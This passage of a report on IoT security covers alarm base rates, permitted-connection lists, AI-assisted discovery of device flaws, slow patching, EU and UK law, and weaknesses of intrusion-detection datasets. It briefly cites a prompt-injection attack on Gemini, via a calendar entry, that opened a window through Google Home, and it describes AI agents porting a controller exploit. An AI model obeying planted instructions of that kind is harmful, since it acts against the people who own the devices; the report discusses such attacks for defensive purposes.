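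This system beat five others at detecting unknown attacks within the same dataset. When moved from one dataset to another, it worked well in one direction and poorly in the other. Ali and colleagues also cite two agents built on larger language models that detected only 61% and 65% of unknown attacks. These agents used GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now old, and newer models may do better.

### Why most alarms are false

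In the test by Hakim and colleagues, 7 to 11% of the records were attacks. On a working network, the share may be thousands of times smaller, so each alarm would be much less likely to indicate a real attack.

Suppose a network has 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It then produces 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Axelsson calculates the share of real alarms with Bayes' theorem:

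$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Here $I$ means that a flow is malicious and $A$ that the detector raises an alarm. With these numbers,

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.99}{0.00001 \times 0.99 + 0.99999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.0098$$

so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Catching every malicious flow would add only one true alarm, whereas lowering the false-positive rate makes a large difference:

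| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

Axelsson's original example was a small office whose computers wrote a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector flagged all 20 intrusion records. At 0.001%, about two-thirds would be real.

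He expected people to stop taking a system seriously if half its alarms were false. No experiments had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

### Judging the device instead of the flow

Detectors can group alarms by device, so that an operator doesn't get a separate alarm for every suspicious flow from the same camera. This suits the operator, who ultimately has to decide whether to disconnect the device. Grouping by device can go further than the methods of Axelsson, who grouped log records into events, and N-BaIoT, which combines evidence from many packets by majority vote.

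Suppose the 10 million flows come from 10,000 devices, each with about 1,000 flows a day, and five infected devices produce 20 malicious flows each. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a healthy device has on average one wrongly flagged flow a day. If these errors are independent, the chance of eight or more is

$$P(K \ge 8) \approx \sum_{k=8}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-1}}{k!} \approx 0.00001$$

An infected device will almost certainly pass that limit, since the detector catches 99% of its 20 malicious flows.

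| When the system raises an alarm | True alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| For every flagged flow | 99 | 10,000 |
| For a device with at least one flagged flow | 5 | 6,300 |
| For a device with at least eight flagged flows | 5 | 0.1 |

With the same error rates, the detector now gives one false alarm every ten days, but only if false flags are scattered at random. If an update changes the traffic of 200 identical cameras, all 200 may exceed the limit on the same morning. The rule would also miss almost every infection if the 100 malicious flows came from 100 different devices.

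With a fixed daily count, the operator has to wait even when the evidence is overwhelming. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) combines an autoencoder with a test that can stop as soon as there is enough evidence. Such a test adds up how much more likely each result is for an infected device than for a healthy one.

For example, suppose the autoencoder flags 90% of packets from infected devices and 5% from healthy ones. Each flagged packet adds $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.9$ to the total, and each unflagged packet adds $\ln(0.10/0.95) \approx -2.3$. With an alarm limit of 6.9, three flagged packets in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. This calculation also assumes independent errors, so a run of false flags could cause a false alarm.

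### Attacks that look normal

A detector that examines short windows of traffic may miss a slow attack. If a hijacked thermostat tries one password every ten minutes, the longest window in N-BaIoT, one minute, contains at most one attempt. A day of traffic would contain 144 attempts, which should stand out on a device that normally contacts a single server. Longer windows can therefore help, but the attacker has more time before the alarm. An attacker may also slow down deliberately, as in the evasion attacks described earlier.

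Some attacks hardly change the traffic at all. Warming the thermostat with a lamp, for example, falsifies only the temperature inside its packets.

If a device is infected before training, its malicious traffic becomes part of the baseline. Mirsky and colleagues warn that Kitsune may miss an attacker who is already on the network when it starts learning, and suggest running a signature program alongside it. Meidan and colleagues recorded each device right after installation to get clean traffic, but this doesn't help if the device already had malware when the owner bought it. For that case, they propose using a model trained on an identical device elsewhere, but leave testing this to later work.

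The baseline can also become outdated. Meidan and colleagues made sure their recordings included rare events, such as a camera starting up, but an update can make a device do something it has never done. A thermostat might begin sending reports to a new server, which could look like an infection. A detector that learns the new behaviour automatically might learn an attacker's behaviour the same way, but if it waits for approval, a person has to check every update.

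### A list of permitted connections

The maker of a simple device can specify its normal behaviour, so no model has to learn it. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) sets out a standard way to do this. Its example is a light bulb controlled by phone through an internet server. The bulb needs to contact that server but has no reason to contact a printer, a refrigerator or a news site.

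When the bulb joins the network, it sends the web address of its maker's list of permitted connections. A program on the network, called a MUD manager after the standard's initials, downloads the list and turns it into rules for the router or switch, which can then block any other connection. The list can name particular servers or broader groups, such as devices from the same maker. A printer's list might let anyone print but allow only computers on the local network to change its settings.

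A list of the connections a device is allowed would have blocked much of what Mirai did. A camera that may contact only its maker's server can't search the internet for victims or flood a stranger's website, and an outsider can't log in to it. The list applies from the first packet and doesn't depend on a record of the device's normal, uninfected traffic, so it can also restrict a device that arrives already infected. If an update requires a new server, the maker can publish a new list with the update.

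The approach depends on makers publishing accurate lists and networks enforcing them. Lear and colleagues describe the lists as suggestions, which the network's administrator may change. Administrators can also assign a list to an older device that doesn't send an address. A hijacked device might claim to be another product with a more permissive list, unless the network can verify its identity, for example with a digital certificate.

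A list also can't stop an attack through a permitted connection. If a criminal takes over the light bulb maker's server, the bulb will still accept its commands. In the calendar attack on Gemini, the command to open the window came through Google Home, which the window's list would have to permit. Lear and colleagues add that the lists don't replace security fixes and don't suit general-purpose computers or devices that communicate very broadly. A useful list would be hard to write for a television box that can install any app.

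Learned detectors have trouble with varied devices too, as the baby monitor showed. They work best on predictable devices, which are also the easiest to write a list of allowed connections for. For a thermostat or light bulb, a well-enforced list may therefore protect as well as a learned detector and raise far fewer false alarms, although Lear and colleagues don't measure this. A detector adds more on a camera or baby monitor, where it can check for unusual amounts of traffic on allowed connections.

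## Finding, ranking and fixing flaws in devices

Detectors and lists of permitted connections limit what an attacker can do with a flaw, but the flaw stays in the device until someone finds it and the maker fixes it. In 2026, AI made finding flaws much faster and cheaper. Fixes haven't kept up, and connected devices are among the hardest products to fix.

### From a firmware file to a confirmed flaw

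Researchers often start with the firmware file that a maker publishes for updates. A tool unpacks this compressed file into an operating system, web pages, settings and often dozens of programs. Some problems are visible at this stage, such as a password in a settings file or an outdated component with known weaknesses.

The programs on a device are in machine code, which is very hard for people to read. A decompiler translates it into something like the original source code, but without the programmers' comments and with meaningless names such as "function 2041". A language model can infer that function 2041 probably checks a login, and can trace data from the network through the program to look for places where that data could do harm.

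Suppose a camera's owner can name it, and a function in the camera's program copies that name into a 64-byte space in memory without checking its length. A 100-byte name would overwrite the next 36 bytes, which might let an attacker take control of the program. A model that reads this function would report a flaw, but the report would be false if another function had already cut every name to 60 bytes.

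To check whether a reported flaw is real, researchers can run the camera's program in an emulator, which imitates the camera's processor, and enter a long name. A crash at the suspect line is good evidence of a flaw. If nothing happens, the report may be false, or the program may have stopped early because the emulator has no image chip. Missing hardware can also cause crashes that would not happen on a real camera, so someone still has to check the results.

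### Ten network stacks in 90 hours

In November 2026, the security company Forescout published a test of AI on TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Many manufacturers use the same stacks in industrial equipment, medical devices and routers. Geller reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) that the researchers found 99 vulnerabilities in ten stacks in 90 hours, and estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI.

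*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how researchers searched for these flaws. They used records of earlier investigations to write 32 rules for code scanners, which flagged suspicious patterns. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flagged code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the problem, and the researchers could step in to guide it.

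The scan produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312, about a third. Of the confirmed flaws, 66 were new, and the researchers rated 52% of the new ones as high or critical severity. Siemens has identified affected controllers in three of its building automation product lines.

The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and validation took about 80, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 in total, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw, not counting the researchers' pay.

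The comparison with nine months of manual work somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the 90 hours don't include building the system and the researchers had already studied seven of the ten stacks in the earlier project. Even with rules drawn from past investigations, the system rediscovered only 40% of the previously known flaws (Sugue, 2026, *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*). A maker therefore can't assume that a product is safe because it passes such a scan.

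Sugue also reports that analyzing compiled software cost about six times as much as analyzing source code and took twice as long. This gives device makers an advantage, since they have the source code of their products and outsiders often don't.

### More flaws, and more exploited ones

Yearly entries in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws, more than doubled in 2026. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

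VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable. This means the number of exploited flaws grows in proportion to the total. 1.4% of these totals would be about 670 flaws in 2025 and 1,400 so far in 2026.

Other figures differ on how fast exploitation is growing. Google reports an increase of almost 100% (Woollacott, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, 2026). Cisco's research unit Talos found that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the U.S. government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% (Hinton, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, 2026).

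That government list is incomplete. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers exploited eight flaws in VulnCheck's decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, and that none of OpenEMR's flaws was on the list.

Percentages such as 1.4% also depend on how many minor flaws enter the catalog. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones, partly because more organizations can now assign CVE numbers. That raises the number of published flaws without changing how dangerous any of them is.

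### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Security teams can't fix every flaw at once, so they have to decide which to fix first. Many rank flaws by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10 that reflects how much damage a flaw could do and how hard it is to exploit. But attackers never target most of the flaws rated severe.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes a score for each flaw in the catalog. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes the score as a modeled probability of exploitation within 30 days.

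EPSS uses gradient boosting, the method behind several of the attack detectors described earlier. Its inputs include a flaw's age, type and severity, the product's maker, the wording of the description, and whether exploit code is public. Sensors on many networks record exploitation attempts, and the model learns from these records which features predict attacks. FIRST updates the scores daily because the inputs change, for instance when someone publishes exploit code.

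FIRST tested the third version of EPSS on about 139,000 flaws, using scores from October 2023 and attacks over the following 30 days. In the table, coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers did exploit:

| Rule | Share of flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
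| Fix flaws with an EPSS score of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

Suppose a hospital team has 1,000 unfixed flaws and can deal with ten a week, and attackers will exploit 14 of the flaws (1.4%). Working through the whole list would take 100 weeks. If both rules performed as they did in the test, the severity rule would select 574 flaws, more than a year's work, including about 12 of the 14. The EPSS rule would select 27, less than three weeks' work, including about nine of the 14.

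The team would miss the other five unless their scores rose in time. It may not have long, since attackers began exploiting five of the OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of when they were added to the catalog.

AI may also be making public exploits a less reliable input for ranking flaws. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent flaws, and that many other supposed exploits contain no exploit code. A model that counts either kind as a working exploit would overestimate the danger.

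EPSS has further gaps for connected devices. Sensors record many attacks on common routers but probably few on a rare industrial controller, so the model has less data to learn from. An open debugging interface left on a television box at the factory may never get a CVE number, and EPSS doesn't score flaws without one. EPSS also doesn't account for what a device does, so a score that a team would ignore for a lamp may deserve attention for the compressor controller of a vaccine store. Forescout recommends considering whether an attacker can reach the device, whether the flaw is exploitable and what would happen to operations.

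### Thousands of reports, few repairs

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how far fixing flaws can fall behind finding them. Since April 2026, the company has let partners use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. It also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and records those reports in a public ledger.

In early September, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 more as reported to maintainers, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In November, the figures were 217 and 4,866, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In about two months, the number of reports awaiting a fix grew by 2,770 and the number of recorded fixes by 15.

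VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 of the project's findings to get a repair rate of 0.6%. That comparison is unfair because most of these findings were unreviewed candidates. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

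The ledger may also lag behind the repairs, since Anthropic didn't update it between May and early September. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects, which is still only about one in eight.

A model can write a report in minutes, but a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, fix it without breaking anything else and release a new version. False reports also take up maintainers' time. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that many devices contain, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner. The scanner leaves much of the checking to maintainers, which may explain why its reports did so much worse than the externally reviewed findings.

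Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maker a fixed period to repair it before they publish the details. From 2027, Anthropic will shorten its period from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic is making the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime.

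### Why devices wait longest

The operator of a web server can install a new version of curl as soon as it appears, but a camera's owner has to wait for the camera's maker, which may be waiting for someone else. Sugue says a fix for a network stack often passes from the original developer through firmware and product vendors before it reaches the organization that uses the device. If three companies each take 30 days, one after another, the fix arrives after 90 days. With a 30-day disclosure period, attackers could know the flaw's details for the last 60.

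The maker may not know that its product contains the stack if a supplier built it into a chip's software. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would let the maker and the buyer check. Forescout recommends that buyers demand one, along with a stated support period.

Even products with well-established update systems can take a long time to fix. The Hacker News reports in *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) that Google's and Anthropic's models each found the same flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts most personal computers. Updates were still rolling out in December. Many connected devices lack a well-established update system, their owners rarely look for updates, and a maker that has gone out of business won't issue any.

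Hospitals and factories can't easily stop a patient monitor or a production line to install new firmware, and a failed update may do more immediate harm than the flaw it was meant to fix.

### Protecting a device that stays flawed

If nobody can repair a device, its owner can make it harder to reach. Suppose a building's heating controller shares a network with 500 office computers, and an attacker could reach it by hijacking any of them. If the owner moves the controller to a separate network segment and allows only one maintenance computer to contact it, the attacker has to go through that computer, so the controller's protection depends on how secure that computer is.

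Switching off unneeded functions also helps. Forescout suggests disabling old remote login and file transfer services and web administration pages where possible. This keeps attackers from reaching any flaws in those services, but it doesn't work if the flaw is in the network stack, which the device needs for all communication. The stack processes incoming packets before the device can ask for a password, so a strong password doesn't help either.

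A filter in front of the device can block messages that trigger a known flaw. In the camera example, it could reject any name longer than 64 bytes. Security companies call this virtual patching. A filter can be ready long before new firmware, but someone has to write a rule for each flaw, and the filter can't check encrypted messages unless it can decrypt them.

Forescout's chief executive argues that operators should prioritize containing risk over patching. The company sells products for this, but the advice makes sense for devices that will never receive another update. It is less useful in homes, where few people know how to divide a network, and the router they would use to do it may also be the weakest device. Forescout ranks routers as the riskiest type of device in the organizations it studied, with about a third of the most critical vulnerabilities.

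### What the law requires of makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software products that connect to a network or another device. Some products with their own safety rules, such as cars and medical devices, are exempt.

The reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Serious security incidents require similar reports. The duties also cover products already on the market. They don't apply to a flaw that nobody has exploited, so most flaws that AI finds won't require a report.

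Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027. From then on, makers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws or insecure default settings, and must keep a list of each product's software components. They must also provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

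These design and update requirements don't apply to a product sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies it later. Devices already in homes and factories will therefore remain a problem for years. The law requires makers that close down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, their customers, but it doesn't require anyone to take over the updates.

Britain's product security regime, in force since April 29, 2024, covers consumer products. It bans universal default passwords, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. However, the law sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

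### Who benefits more from finding flaws faster?

Defenders can search a product before they sell it, when a repair costs little and no attacker has a copy. How much this helps depends on whether attackers' tools would find the same flaws. Suppose a product has ten flaws and the maker's scan finds four of them, the 40% share that Forescout's system rediscovered. If an attacker's scan would find the same four, repairing them leaves the attacker with nothing. But if the attacker's scan has an independent 40% chance of finding each of the other six, the chance that it finds at least one is

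$$1 - 0.6^6 \approx 0.95$$

Real scans probably overlap somewhat in what they find, as the UEFI flaw suggests. This overlap helps makers before release, because their own scans show them flaws that others would find. After release, the overlap helps attackers, who can find the same flaws while owners wait for an update.

AI also lets people with less skill search for flaws. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models, although he had no coding experience. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. He reported it, but someone else could have sold it.

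Turning a flaw into a reliable attack takes separate work, especially on unusual hardware. Forescout's researchers used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of industrial controller to another. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with the controller permanently disabled, Kovacs reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (2026). That result might be enough for sabotage, but a botnet operator needs devices that still work.

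Known flaws are easier to exploit. In October 2026, attackers targeted Danfoss refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes a test of how quickly and cheaply an AI agent could reproduce three flaws that Zaltzman's team had already found in Danfoss controllers. Getting from the firmware to full control took 30 minutes. Nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in, so the test doesn't show that they used AI or these flaws. It suggests that a supermarket has little time to install an update after researchers publish a flaw.

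So far, AI seems to have helped researchers more than attackers. In July 2026, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But many of these flaws were recent, and the share may rise as attackers catch up. The flaws are also attractive targets, since half let an attacker run code remotely (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

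Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the existing code, as Dontje (2026) argues in *There's only so much code*. That would favor defenders of software that still receives updates, because each repair permanently removes a flaw. On an unsupported camera, every newly published flaw remains open to attackers, including AI worms. Using AI to find flaws therefore probably helps the makers of new, well-supported products, but it also probably helps attackers wherever old devices stay connected.

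## What large volumes of device data add and where they mislead

Owners of devices that will never get another update depend on noticing attacks early, but a single network shows only a small part of what attackers are doing. Companies and researchers therefore collect records from many devices and networks. In device security, "big data" mostly means five kinds of record:

- Traffic records show which addresses communicated, when, and with how many packets.
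- Device logs list logins, restarts, errors and updates.
- Internet-wide scans send a short request to every public address and record which devices answer.
- Decoy devices imitate vulnerable products and record what attackers try on them.
- Shared threat reports list addresses, files and flaws that other organizations have seen attackers use.

GreyNoise, a security company with sensors across the internet, recorded 147.8 million sessions of scanning and attack attempts in 103 days, or about 1.4 million a day. The sessions targeted products from 18 makers of network equipment.

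### What one network can't show

When a camera starts contacting an unfamiliar server, its owner can't easily tell whether the cause is an update or an infection. A company that monitors 4,000 cameras of the same model can check whether the others do the same. If 3,900 of them contact that server in the same week, the maker has probably issued an update, but if only three do, an infection is more likely. The comparison fails if an attacker hijacks most of the cameras at once, because the infected behavior then looks normal.

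Data from many devices also helps with rare events. If a certain attack hits one device in 10,000 each day, the first case in a building with 50 devices will come after 200 days on average. A manufacturer that monitors 100,000 devices will see about ten cases a day and will soon have enough to train a model on.

Pooled sensors can also detect a new botnet before it reaches a particular network. Suppose infected devices together check a million random addresses a second, out of about 4.3 billion. On average, they take 72 minutes to reach any given address but less than a second to reach the first of 5,000 decoys. Other networks then have about an hour to block the attack, if someone recognizes it and distributes a rule in time.

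### Warnings before a flaw is public

Attackers' activity sometimes gives a much longer warning. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* reports that surges in scanning and attacks on a maker's products preceded the announcement of a new flaw by a median of 11 days. The surges against Cisco equipment began 39 days before the company disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 24-day lead for a flaw in MikroTik routers. For Fortinet, the lead was only one day.

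Surges in attacker activity are a weaker warning than the Cisco case suggests. In data from December 14, 2025 to March 27, 2026, a vulnerability disclosure followed about half of the surges within three weeks, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*. That is 36% more than chance would produce, which implies that a disclosure would also have followed about 37% of randomly chosen dates within three weeks. Makers of network equipment announce flaws so often that many surges will precede an announcement by chance.

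In an earlier analysis of 216 spikes, GreyNoise found that a new flaw followed the vast majority of them within six weeks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this happened after nearly two-thirds of the spikes in the newer data.

A surge points to a maker but not to a particular flaw, and usually no fix exists yet. An operator can still restrict remote access to that maker's devices and plan a time to install the update. GreyNoise found that the number of sessions predicted disclosures of flaws, but the number of attackers' addresses alone did not.

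### Where the public datasets come from

Most published detectors learn from traffic that researchers record in a laboratory, because real traffic is private and nobody knows for certain which parts of it are malicious. In the laboratory, researchers launch the attacks themselves, so they can label them.

Researchers have raised doubts about this work since at least 2010, when Sommer and Paxson examined how varied traffic, errors with serious consequences and hard-to-interpret anomalies complicate machine learning for intrusion detection. In 2022, Arp and colleagues described faults across security research, including biased data and unsuitable tests, as *GreenNIDS* (2026) recounts. In 2024, Flood and colleagues found six recurring problems in seven popular datasets. According to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), these include wrong or ambiguous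 labels, features that depend heavily on each other and artificially generated variety.

All the IoT device traffic in Bot-IoT, one of the datasets used in the evasion experiments described earlier, comes from simulated devices. *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (2018) describes how scripts on virtual machines simulated five household devices, including a fridge and a garage door that opened at random. Four attacking machines ran standard tools on a schedule. The researchers labeled each record by the sender's and receiver's addresses, so a model that receives those addresses can just learn the labeling rule.

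Only 9,543 of the records in the Bot-IoT dataset are normal. Debicha and colleagues put the total at 72 million, so a program that labeled every record an attack would be 99.987% accurate.

*CICIoT2023* (Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) is more realistic in that it uses real devices, which the researchers attacked from Raspberry Pi computers. They recorded each attack separately and labeled the entire recording as that attack, even though it may have included some ordinary traffic. They collected normal traffic over 16 hours without attacks. Only 2.4% of the dataset's 46.7 million records are normal, according to *Emulation-Based Dataset EmuIoT-VT for NIDS in IoT Systems*.

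TON_IoT combines real and emulated home devices with industrial sensors. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (Guerra-Manzanares and Huang, 2026) points out that normal traffic is scarce here too, and that floods and scans dominate the attacks. Edge-IIoTset contains 14 kinds of attack on a network with 13 real sensors. Hakim and colleagues found effectively no UDP in the traffic they used for training. Devices normally use UDP to look up internet addresses, so a model trained on that traffic would have almost no examples of ordinary lookups.

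### Clues that exist only in the laboratory

Floods produce far more packets than other attacks. To even out the numbers, Neto and colleagues averaged each feature over 100 packets for floods but over only 10 for normal traffic and other attacks. This difference may let a model identify floods from the averaging alone. For example, if a feature is 1 for packets that use a certain protocol and 0 otherwise, its average over 10 packets must be a multiple of 0.1, so a value of 0.37 can only come from a flood. Neto and colleagues don't report whether their models used this clue, which wouldn't exist on a working network.

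Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of another clue, the date and time of each traffic flow. They studied a newer dataset with 3.6 million records, in which each type of attack had its own recording period. About 30% of the normal traffic came from a separate, earlier period, and the rest was mixed in with the attack recordings. A gradient boosting model using 55 features that describe traffic volume and timing had an average F1 score of 92.6% over the normal and attack classes. Adding the date and time raised the score to 99.3%.

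Decision trees can use time stamps to learn, for example, that traffic from a particular afternoon is probably malicious. That helps on test records from the same afternoon but not on traffic from the following week. A linear model gained nothing from the time stamps because it can only learn that later traffic is more or less suspicious, not pick out separate periods.

Network addresses offered a similar shortcut, since a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows in six of the seven attack categories. Yet removing the addresses hardly changed the gradient boosting score, which fell from 88.4% to 88.1%. The score rose to 92.6% only when the researchers also removed port numbers and protocol details. Models may therefore do better on unfamiliar recordings with fewer features, but the gain could be chance, because the scores came from three runs and had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage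 points.

### A million copies of the same flood

A flood sends nearly the same packet over and over, so a million records of it may teach a model little more than the first hundred. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If every pair among $n$ records has correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent records. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million records are worth about 100, and a billion are worth hardly any more. Records from a second botnet or another building would add much more information.

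Although Bot-IoT is a large dataset, Bhilwarawala and colleagues got only 38 test samples from it after balancing the normal and attack records. Their detector classified all 38 as attacks, but 22 were normal. They rightly left this result out of their comparison.

Near-copies also distort tests. Researchers usually test a model on records kept out of training, often 20% of the total. If they choose these at random, 1,000 almost identical flood records are split into about 800 for training and 200 for testing, so a model can score well by remembering the flood. Industrial sensor data have the same problem, according to the review *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), because each reading closely resembles the one before it.

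Keeping whole recordings out of training prevents a model from being tested on recordings it has already partly seen. Roy and Minu found that splitting the data randomly instead made models seem better at catching attacks, raising the share detected by up to 14 percentage points, from 79.7% to 93.7%. But the random split also produced more false alarms, and the overall F1 score fell in three of four comparisons, though not always by much.

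### Tests on another network

The cross-network tests described earlier found large drops in performance, but that may be because the models had too little information. The datasets shared only 16 features in the test by Hakim and colleagues and seven in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*.

Guerra-Manzanares and Huang largely avoided this problem by using one tool to calculate the same features from the raw traffic of four datasets. They repeated this with two other tools and tested four kinds of model. Accuracy was mostly around 0.9 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but fell to around 0.5 on the other datasets. The models usually still caught most attacks, but they also flagged a lot of normal traffic. A lack of shared features therefore can't fully explain why models do worse on other datasets.

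The figure of 0.5 is hard to interpret exactly because the paper describes the test sets as balanced in one place and as keeping their original proportions in another. If they were balanced, 0.5 would be no better than chance. Some combinations also worked much better than average, such as training on MedBIoT, a dataset of spreading botnets, and testing on CICIoT2023 with features from the tool Zeek.

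The share of attacks in a test can change which network seems harder. In samples that Hakim and colleagues call balanced, their decision tree had an F1 score of 0.17 on the second network and 0.53 on the third. With the natural share of attacks, the scores were 0.18 and 0.13. They conclude that balancing reversed the order, but the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the "balanced" samples contained about 10% attacks for the second network and 37% for the third. The third network probably looked easier mainly because its sample contained more attacks.

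### Devices that change after training

A model can also become less accurate on the network where it was trained. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) followed 21 types of device in a laboratory for more than two years. They trained a random forest to recognize each type, using traffic from the last three months of 2021. It had an F1 score of 0.974 on other traffic from those months, but its performance began to decline in mid-2022.

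This is concept drift, which firmware updates and new software can cause. The model continued to recognize six device types reliably and got worse at recognizing eleven. For the other four, including a home hub, its performance dropped and later recovered. Overall performance also partly recovered in late 2023, so a single good month doesn't show that a model is still up to date.

Retraining every week on all the new traffic almost eliminated the decline, but it required about 33,000 labels a week, or 92 hours of work at ten seconds per label. Azizi and colleagues found that if operators can label only some of the traffic, labeling a random sample works better than labeling the flows that look most unusual, which reflect only part of the change. They studied device identification, and attacks may change faster because attackers try to avoid detection.

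A fairer test of a detector trains it on earlier records and tests it on later ones, since an installed detector also has to deal with traffic that didn't exist during its training. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compared such a split with a random one on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset from an office-like network. It also tested the models on types of attack that were missing from training:

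| Model | Known attacks caught, random split | Known attacks caught, split by time | New types of attack caught, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% |

With the split by time, the models also wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.6% of normal flows, although the researchers had set the threshold to flag only 1%.

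The split by time had little effect on the tree-based models, but this doesn't mean that drift is harmless, because the original dataset covers just five days. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, however researchers split it. The same limitation probably explains why a split by time lowered the F1 score of Bhilwarawala and colleagues' detector by only 0.009. The much larger drop on new types of attack matters more to an operator, because attackers don't limit themselves to the types in a dataset.

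Researchers can also undo the benefit of splitting data by time if they let information from the later period into the model. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* warns about letting windows of readings overlap the dividing line and about using the test data to choose alarm thresholds.

Drift can also go unnoticed when a model's overall score improves. In *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026), a model's score for separating attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.773 to 0.908 over three successive periods, but its score for recognizing reconnaissance, the probing that often precedes an attack, fell from 0.458 to 0.093.

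### How scale helps attackers

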